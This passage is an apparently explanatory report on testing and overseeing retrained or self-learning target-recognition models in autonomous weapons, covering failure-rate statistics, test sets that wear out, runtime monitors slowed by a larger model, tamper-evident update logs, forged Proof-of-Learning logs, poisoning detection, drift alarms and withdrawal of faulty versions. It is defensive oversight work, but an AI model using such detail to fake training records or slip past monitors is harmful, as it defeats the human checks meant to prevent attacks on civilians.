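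Suppose a version mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank once in every 1,000 independent trials on average. Its chance of avoiding the mistake is 0.999 in one trial and 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, in 3,000 trials. A team that sees no mistakes in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, after n independent trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

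| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the team sees one failure, it needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the same claim.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be far too high. In the earlier threshold example, a drone observed 980 objects that were not valid targets. At that rate, it would report about one of them as a target per flight. To reduce this to one false report per hundred flights, the model could make no more than one mistake in 98,000 objects. Showing that would take nearly 300,000 trials without a failure.

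The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 video frames show only 30 lorries, and the model gives the same answer for every frame of a given lorry, the team has run only 30 trials and the bound is 1 in 10. The vehicles must also resemble those the weapon will meet. Testing on 3,000 lorries filmed on a summer range would give little evidence of how the model performs on snow-covered lorries at the front.

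When an enemy starts disguising its tanks in a new way, thirty pictures of them may be enough to show that an updated version of the weapon finds most of them. Showing that it also leaves civilian vehicles alone takes thousands of pictures of civilian vehicles. A force is unlikely to take that many in the hours after the disguise appears, so it needs to collect most of them in peacetime.

Testers can get more tests from a small collection of pictures by editing them in ways that should not change the answer. The AI guidebook calls this metamorphic testing. For example, lengthening the pipe on a lorry should never turn the lorry into a tank. Version B of the toy model fails this test because it ignores the first lorry but reports the one with the longer pipe as a tank. A tester could have found this fault without photographing a lorry with a longer pipe. However, ten edited pictures of one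 lorry are not ten independent trials, so they help testers find faults but not estimate how common those faults are.

### Why a test wears out

A test strict enough for one update may be too weak for twenty. A version with an unacceptable mistake rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 3,000-trial test. If engineers submit twenty such versions over a year, the chance that the test stops them all is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes.

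This example is pessimistic, because most updates from a competent team should be acceptable. If only four of the twenty were bad, the chance that at least one of them passed would be about 19 per cent. Longer tests also help. With 6,000 trials and no failures allowed, each bad version has about a 0.25 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of twenty passes falls to about 5 per cent. An approver who expects frequent updates should base the test length on the number of updates, not on the risk from a single one.

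These figures assume fresh trials for every update. Using the same images again causes a different problem, because the scores start to flatter the model. Suppose twenty versions would all be right 95 per cent of the time in use. On a set of 1,000 images, luck alone typically moves a score by about 0.7 points in either direction, and the best of the twenty will probably score about 96.3 per cent. A team that releases that version because of its score has picked the luckiest one. (Versions retrained from the same starting weights tend to share mistakes, so the real effect would usually be smaller.)

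Engineers also learn from the failures they see. If the test set contains only the lorry with the shorter pipe, they can keep adjusting the weights until that lorry scores below 0.70, and they might end up with a model like Version B.

The Department of Defense's manual addresses part of this problem by dividing the images into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers. The fourth, the independent test set, stays hidden from the developers and contains no images from the others. It must include unfamiliar examples and grow over time.

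Even a hidden test set gradually becomes less useful, because the developers learn something about it from every pass or fail. But if the team replaced all the images each time, it couldn't check whether old mistakes had come back, which is the purpose of a regression test. The team needs a permanent set for known mistakes and a fresh one for estimating how often the new version fails. It should also limit how many versions the developers may submit for testing on each fresh set.

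### Safety functions and operating states

For the loitering munition, the critical safety features to retest include the off switch, the limit on the search area and the block on attacking narrow objects.

The team should test a frozen runtime monitor again with each new model, even if the monitor's digest still matches, because the model can affect the monitor without changing its files. In the earlier example, the monitor checked the munition's position every half-second, and the munition flew 20 metres between checks. Suppose the new model is larger and slows down a processor it shares with the monitor, so the checks happen only once a second. At 180 metres from the edge, the monitor still calculates that 160 metres will remain at the next check, so it lets the munition continue. But only 140 metres will remain, and the turn takes 150. The munition crosses the boundary even though the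 monitor's approved code has not changed. To catch this kind of fault, the team has to run the new model on the weapon's own processor.

The autonomous systems guidebook allows weaker evidence for the learned software when a validated monitor is on board, because the monitor can intervene. This is reasonable for flying and for staying inside a defined area. But having a monitor shouldn't reduce the testing of target recognition, because the monitor can't reliably detect the model's errors there.

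Under the directive, testers must also look for new operating states. An operating state describes what the weapon is doing at a given moment, such as searching or attacking. A state transition matrix is a table of the moves that the weapon can make from one state to another. A simple one for the munition might look like this:

| From | To search | To attack | To break off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | Yes |
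| Attack | No | – | Yes |
| Break off | Yes | No | – |

If engineers added a mode for following a vehicle back to its base, the table would gain a row and a column. Retraining the recognition model adds neither, so version A has the same table as the approved version, even though it attacks the lorry.

Testers can make the matrix more useful by recording what triggers each change of state. They could divide the search-to-attack entry by type of object and give how often the munition attacked each type in tests. For the lorry with the shorter pipe, the entry would be 0 per cent for the approved version and 100 per cent for version A. The directive's definition allows this because it says the matrix characterises the weapon's "ability" to change state and does not limit the entries to yes or no.

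The drawback of this reading is that any successful retraining changes the matrix, because the entry for tanks with tyres also rises from 0 to 100 per cent in every version that works. Under the directive, such a change "may" require new operational tests of the whole weapon, as the operational test office directs. The office could sensibly require extra tests of tanks with tyres when only that entry has changed, and hold back the version when an entry for a civilian object has risen. The test plan should set these rules before the first update, whether or not the same change also reopens the senior review.

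### From simulation to hardware

A weapon can meet billions or even trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action, according to the autonomous systems guidebook. Simulation can cover far more of them than test flights can, because it can run faster than real time and nobody gets hurt. But it is fast only because it leaves out some real-world detail, so a simulated tyre, for example, may be too clean or reflect light incorrectly.

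The guidebook recommends alternating between large, cheap tests and small, realistic ones. The team first runs the recognition model through a large batch of simulated scenes to find where the model begins to fail. It then runs the expensive, realistic tests near that boundary, because a test that the model is certain to pass or fail provides little information. For the toy model, the team would fly the munition over vehicles that score close to 0.70. If the flight results differ from the simulation, the engineers correct the simulation and run the batch again.

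Tests chosen this way are good for finding faults, but the team can't use them in the 3/n formula. Vehicles picked because they are hard to classify would exaggerate the failure rate in ordinary use, and a sample that missed the hard ones would understate it.

After simulation, the team tests the model on the weapon's processor, with simulated images in place of the camera, and then on a complete munition. Engineers often have to compress a model to fit a small processor, usually by storing its weights less precisely. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to consider the effects of compression. Version C of the toy model passed every test in the draft envelope with weights of 0.67, 0.00 and 0.33. If the munition's processor can store weights only in steps of 0.25, they become 0.75, 0.00 and 0.25, which are the weights of version B, the version the team rejected. The team should therefore repeat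 the regression test on the compressed file, and the record should hold that file's digest.

Before a live flight, it is also worth looking for dangers in how people and software work together. The guidebook describes a 2023 case in which experts examined plans to test an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. Although the plans had already been through the mandatory safety processes, the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the software, and the team made 49 changes to its flight-test procedures. A small update may not need such a full analysis, but one that changes when the weapon hands a decision to its operator does.

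### Who decides, and who checks the decision

The approvers should write down the pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a team under pressure may decide that a score just below the mark is good enough. A new version that has passed the image tests but has not yet flown could still be useful if a person confirms each target. The military could lift that requirement after the version passes the remaining tests.

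Frequent updates also require a permanent test team. A programme normally shrinks or shuts down its test team and facilities once a weapon is in service. For weapons with AI, the Department of Defense's guidebook advises programmes to keep and fund the team and facilities, and to plan to demonstrate again that a changed weapon complies with Directive 3000.09.

The Pentagon has since shrunk the office that would check much of this work. Hegseth ordered the office to drop all functions not required by law in a May 2025 memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). Its staff would fall from 94 to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). The order also removed most of its contractors, between 100 and 200 people, according to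 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not affect safety, since the armed services run the tests themselves. But GAO, the congressional audit office, later found that although the changes had streamlined some processes, they had left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. The staff also lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

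Retrained weapons would add to that load. If 50 types of weapon (an invented number) each received a weekly update, the office's 45 people would have 2,600 sets of test results to review each year, or about 58 each. The office would have to examine a sample and leave the rest to the service that wants the update. Its role under Directive 3000.09 also rests partly on Pentagon policy, which may protect it less from further cuts than a law would. An approver should therefore find out whether anyone outside the service has looked at the results.

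### What fits into an hour, a day and a month

The tyre scenario allows only hours for an update. The table gives rough estimates of what a team could test in that time and in longer periods if it already has its stored images, simulator and test equipment.

| Time | What the team can test | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | Both versions on tens of thousands of stored images, with automated checks of the safety functions | How the model handles new images and behaves in flight |
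| A day | A few thousand newly labelled images, the compressed model on the weapon's processor and a few flights | How often rare mistakes occur in flight, and what happens in other weather |
| A month | A few thousand live encounters in several kinds of terrain, with a team playing the enemy | Whether the enemy has changed the disguise in the meantime |

Checking labels and flying tests usually take longer than running the software. At 20 images a second, one computer can run both versions on 30,000 images in 50 minutes. If checking a label takes ten seconds, one person needs more than eight hours for 3,000 new images, and the draft envelope requires two people to check each training label. With five flights a day and 20 different vehicles on each, 3,000 encounters take 30 days.

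An hour of testing can therefore show that an update has not brought back known mistakes. It can also support a claim about rare mistakes if the stored civilian images are numerous, still representative and unused in earlier tests. It cannot show how the new version behaves in a real aircraft. A force that releases an update after an hour of testing should keep a person confirming targets until at least the one-day tests are complete.

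A weapon that learns continuously can change before a test of it is finished. Suppose it updates its weights once a second and can test itself on 20 images a second. A 3,000-image test would take two and a half minutes, during which the weapon would update its weights 150 times, so the result would describe a version that no longer exists. The autonomous systems guidebook says that tests of such a weapon provide only a "snapshot". Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but the vehicle might no longer cross a ploughed field.

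Testers could examine the learning method instead of each version. They would run many simulated missions from the same starting weights, let the model learn during each one, and test the final version. Each mission would count as one trial. To show that fewer than 1 in 100 missions end with an unacceptable version, they would need about 300 missions without a failure. If a mission lasts 30 days and the simulator runs 100 times faster than real time, this would take one computer 90 days, or 90 computers one day. That is feasible, but the result depends on how well the simulation imitates an enemy trying to mislead the model. The test would also miss unacceptable versions that appear during a mission and disappear before the end, unless testers check at intervals.

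The guidebook also warns that overly burdensome tests could delay useful learning, and that an enemy may be able to exploit a weapon that never adapts. Designers can avoid some of that delay by restoring the pause between learning and use. The weapon would carry two copies of the model, one that learns and one that controls the attack. The learning copy could take over only after its weights had stopped changing and it had passed the regression test. This test could run on board in minutes, but it would use only images labelled before launch. It could show that the weapon still recognised bare tanks and ignored known lorries, but not that it was right about a new object it had just learned to attack. A person would still have to check that before the new copy took control.

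## Recording, monitoring and withdrawing changed versions

As long as every drone in a fleet runs the same frozen software, an inspector needs only one digest to check them all. One digest is no longer enough once the first update goes out, because some drones will receive it days after others. If the drones also learn on their own, there can soon be as many versions as drones. The force then needs better records of which version each drone is running, and a reliable way to take a bad version out of use.

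### What an inspector can check

For central updates, the test team can keep a signed list of the digest of every version that has passed. (A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.) The inspector checks that the drone's digest is on the list. If the weights are frozen but crews can change settings, the inspector checks one fixed digest for the frozen files, then the signature and values in the settings file.

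When a drone learns on board, it produces weights that aren't on any list. The inspector has to use a log of every update to trace the drone's current weights back to the approved starting version and the approved learning code.

| What the force keeps | What a successful check proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A list of approved digests | The drone carries a version that the team tested and released | Whether that version suits this camera and terrain, and whether anyone has withdrawn it since the list came out |
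| A fixed digest and signed settings | The frozen files are the tested ones, and an authorised person chose settings within the permitted ranges | Whether those settings are safe in this place |
| The starting version, the learning code and an update log | The present weights came from the approved ones through the recorded updates | Whether the model learned the right thing |

Each log entry should hold the digests of the new data, of the weights before and after the update, and of the previous entry. If someone alters the entry for night 3, its digest will no longer match the copy in the entry for night 4. This check does not detect entries deleted from the end of the log, so the drone should also send its latest digest to base after each update. The same method can cover central retraining. *Atlas* (2025) describes a chain of signed records from data preparation to deployment. *Trustworthy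 AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests recording the digests of the training data before training starts, so that nobody can substitute a different dataset afterwards.

A log whose links are all intact can still be false. In a method called Proof-of-Learning, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model, and a verifier repeats part of the training to see whether the results match. According to *SciCheck* (2026), researchers later showed that someone could fake logs that pass this check with less work than honest training takes.

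In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a stricter record. Their software fingerprints the weights before and after every update, and repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates. For a language model with 2 billion weights, this slowed training by at most 19 per cent. The software caught almost all data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

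An inspector who repeats 1 per cent of updates, chosen at random, has a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one of 300 false ones, but only a 1 per cent chance of checking a single false one. A small model on a drone may go through few enough updates for an inspector to repeat them all, if the force has kept the training images. The method also relies on a small protected program that the trainer cannot forge or modify. That protection is harder to assume on a drone the enemy may capture than on a computer in a guarded building.

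Even a perfect log does not show that the weapon behaves safely. The earlier toy model treated its own reports as correct and raised the score of a civilian lorry from 0.72 to 0.86. A log of that update would be authentic. The images were real, the learning code was the approved version, and an inspector who repeated the update would get the same weights, but the drone would still attack the lorry.

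### Fifty drones and 1,500 versions

Fifty drones that each learn once a day produce 1,500 versions in 30 days. A model with 10 million weights takes up about 40 megabytes if each weight needs four bytes, so storing all 1,500 would take only about 60 gigabytes. Running the 3,000-image test on every version would take one computer about 63 hours.

Having so many versions makes it much harder to learn from experience. Suppose each drone flies 20 sorties in the month and nobody finds a mistake. If all 50 drones carried the same weights, the force would have 1,000 sorties as evidence, and could be 95 per cent confident that mistakes happen on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of them. If each drone has its own weights, only its own 20 sorties count, and the bound rises to about 15 per cent. Even that bound is optimistic, because the drone's weights changed every night and its 20 sorties did not all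 test the same version.

When drones learn separately, warnings about them also become less useful. Kwik argues that when one unit's drone misidentifies civilians, commanders of other units whose drones run the same software must act too, even if their own drones have never failed. But if the drones have learned separately, a commander cannot tell whether the warning applies to their own drones without testing each one.

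A force can limit divergence among its drones by returning them all to a common version at fixed intervals. *RDumb* (2023) introduced this kind of reset for models that adapt during use. Alternatively, the force can keep the drones' weights fixed and have them send their images to a central team.

| Approach | New versions in 30 days | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone learns every night | 1,500 | Each drone can adapt to its own surroundings | Experience with one drone is weak evidence about the others |
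| Each drone learns, but reloads the common version every seventh night | 1,300 | No drone is more than six nights of learning away from a tested version | The drones lose what they learned |
| A central team retrains weekly on images from all the drones | 4 | Every drone carries a version on the approved list | The images have to reach the team |

In the toy model, with the earlier cap of 0.01 of weight a night, six nights of learning can raise the score of the lorry with the pipe to at most 0.624 and that of the tank with tyres to at most 0.596. Both scores are below the threshold of 0.70, so a weekly reset would prevent the drone from misidentifying the lorry but also from ever learning to find the disguised tank.

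Lim and colleagues similarly criticize full resets because they erase useful learning and happen on schedule whether or not the model needs them. Their remedy is to reset only part of the model, but this leaves each drone with untested weights. For an attack drone, it is better to collect the images before each reset and have the central team train the next common version on them. That keeps much of what the drones have seen and lets the inspector go back to using a short list of digests.

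### The Pentagon's software instruction

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, requires software teams to record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". The clause appears in a part about using AI to develop software, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported it as a rule about that use. The clause would clearly cover an AI model that wrote a drone's navigation code.

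The clause does not require a unit to record which weights each of its drones carried on a given day. A programme office could read it more broadly, since one of the clause's stated aims is to make "AI-driven components" traceable, but an approver should not rely on that reading.

Other parts of the instruction may help with central updates, because they require a verifiable history of how teams built each piece of software, including firmware, and where it came from. If a retrained model counts as software, each release should come with this history. But the instruction's definition of software does not mention weights, and a build history would not include what a drone learned afterwards.

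The Department of War also requires continuous monitoring of performance benchmarks while an AI system is operating, but for a weapon it is difficult to find out how often its outputs were correct.

### Detecting a change in the inputs

For weapons that need senior review, the U.S. Department of Defense requires senior officials to verify before fielding that monitoring is in place to catch changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use. This is in addition to the owner's general duty to monitor. Directive 3000.09 sets no alarm levels itself and leaves standards for collecting data after fielding to the operational test office.

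The simplest monitor compares the model's scores in the field with its scores in tests. Suppose 4 per cent of vehicles in tests scored between 0.50 and 0.70, just below the threshold for being classified as tanks. On a new stretch of road, the drone observes 200 different vehicles, and 30 score in that band instead of the expected 8. Chance alone would seldom produce more than 14, so something has probably changed.

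Software can raise this alarm before anyone has identified the vehicles, but someone has to look at the images to find the cause. The tank with tyres and the lorry with the pipe both score in that band, so a new disguise and a nearby building site could set off the same alarm. A tank disguised as a farm trailer might not set it off.

### Estimating mistakes without the right answers

A change in the inputs does not always make a model worse. To find out whether it has, a force would ideally compare the model's labels with what the targets actually were, but it seldom learns this. A tank that the model failed to recognise, for example, drives away unreported. Kwik cites research showing that American reviews after attacks are slow and short of resources, and often collect incomplete data. Most reviews assess whether the attack achieved its military aim, and few assess the effect on civilians.

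Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm for models that keep adapting and never receive correct labels. It uses the model's own uncertainty as a substitute. In simplified form, the alarm works like this:

1. Before deployment, engineers run the model on labelled images. Suppose it is wrong on 5 per cent of them, and unsure but right on 4 per cent.
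2. They decide how much worse the model may become. If they allow 5 more points, the alarm should sound when the error rate passes 10 per cent.
3. In use, the software counts how often the model is unsure. Suppose this rises to 30 per cent.
4. The software subtracts the 4 per cent of cases in which the model was unsure but right. It concludes that at least 26 per cent of the answers are wrong, and raises the alarm.

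The real method also allows for sampling error. After every update, it recalculates what counts as unsure from the stored labelled images. In experiments with several datasets and adaptation methods, it detected failures reliably without raising false alarms.

The mathematical guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that every failure is caught. It also depends on uncertainty separating right answers from wrong ones about as well in the field as in tests. A model that is confidently wrong sets off no alarm, and an enemy who designs a disguise is trying to cause that kind of mistake.

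The alarm can also be slow, because it tracks the average error since deployment. If the error rate jumps from 5 to 50 per cent after 1,000 images, the average passes 10 per cent after another 125. If the jump comes after 10,000 images, that takes another 1,250, by which time a drone may have made many attacks. Restarting the count after each update would shorten the delay, but each count would then rest on fewer images.

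### When to stop learning

No single sign is reliable enough, so a weapon that learns on the platform should stop learning when any of these appears:

- The inputs or the model's uncertainty pass a set limit. The drone may need to learn most at that moment, but its own labels are also least trustworthy then, so a person should check some images first.
- The model fails on stored images of ordinary tanks or known civilian vehicles.
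- It begins to give almost everything the same few labels.
- Its weights move further from the approved version than the approval allows.
- The log has a gap, or the latest entry does not match the weights on the drone.
- A unit reports a possible attack on a civilian object.

Freezing a model's weights prevents further change but does not correct errors it has already learned. A drone that has learned to attack lorries will keep attacking them after its weights are frozen. Until someone has examined the current version, the force should withdraw it or have a person confirm every target.

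### Withdrawing a version

Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for operators to switch off a weapon's functions, and its ethical principles call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. It doesn't specify who may withdraw a software version from a whole fleet, so the approval should. Any operator or commander should be able to stop using a version at once, and the test team or the theatre command should be able to withdraw it everywhere. Putting a withdrawn version back into use should require two people and new test results.

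Commanders often have to act before they know why a weapon has malfunctioned. Kwik describes three reasonable responses to drones that have mistakenly attacked local civilians: stop using them, use them only where reconnaissance has found no local civilians, or use them only for defence in such places. In a fourth response, the commander suspects that a clothing pattern confuses the model and checks only for people wearing it. Kwik considers this unreasonable because nobody has confirmed the suspicion.

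Each drone needs a protected copy of the earlier version on board so that the crew can go back to it. The crew has to restore the settings along with the weights. If the withdrawn version used a threshold of 0.55 and the crew restored only the weights, the approved version would report the lorry with the pipe, which it scores at 0.57. The software should also refuse to install any older version without a signed order, or an enemy who got into the system could reinstall one with a known weakness. The September instruction requires software to meet tested standards for resilience, including "rollback/recovery mechanisms", but crews still need to practise on the actual drones.

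The previous release may have the same fault as the version that replaced it. If a drone has 30 nightly versions on record, engineers can find the first faulty one in at most five tests by testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the range. This works only if the fault stayed in the model once it appeared. If the cause was a set of images that the enemy staged, the training records should also show which other versions were trained on them.

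A drone that is out of contact cannot receive a withdrawal order. One remedy is to make each software release expire unless its signature is renewed. After it expires, the drone can attack only targets that an operator confirms. With a 24-hour limit, a drone could keep using a withdrawn version for up to a day. A shorter limit reduces that danger but gives the enemy a reason to jam the link until the releases expire. A ship's missile defence system should not shut down this way, so its crew needs an alternative they have already tested.

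If the force withdraws version A because of the lorry and restores the approved version, the drones will also go back to missing tanks disguised with tyres, the problem that prompted the update. Where a link is available, the force can keep version A as an aid and have a person confirm each target. Otherwise it may have to accept missed tanks until version C is ready. The old version of the missile defence system might miss an incoming missile, so withdrawing a faulty update could be more dangerous than keeping it under close supervision. Approvers should compare these risks before release, when they have time to test both versions.

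### The record needed after a wrong engagement

Suppose a drone mistakenly destroys a lorry carrying a pipe. If the force has kept the image and the weights of both versions, an investigator can run the image through each version again. A score of 0.72 from the version on the drone and 0.57 from the approved version would show that the update introduced the mistake. If the drone carried the approved version with a threshold of 0.55, the threshold setting caused the mistake. Without the weights, the investigator could confirm that a digest had changed but could not reproduce the decision.

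Kwik recommends that weapons log all their inputs and outputs, much as an airliner's flight recorder does. For a wrong engagement, the minimum record is:

- the drone's identity, the time and place, and the digests of its model, other code and settings;
- a stored copy of the exact weights and settings, with the names of the people who approved them;
- the images the model received, including earlier ones if they affected its normalisation statistics;
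- the labels and scores it produced, what the runtime monitor did, and any action by an operator;
- every update since the approved version, with its data and test results;
- what people later found out about the target, and how they found out.

A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it strikes, so the unit should copy the weights and settings before launch, and the munition should send its final images and scores while it still has a link. If it has no link, investigators will still know from the copy which model it carried, as long as the weights stayed fixed in flight.
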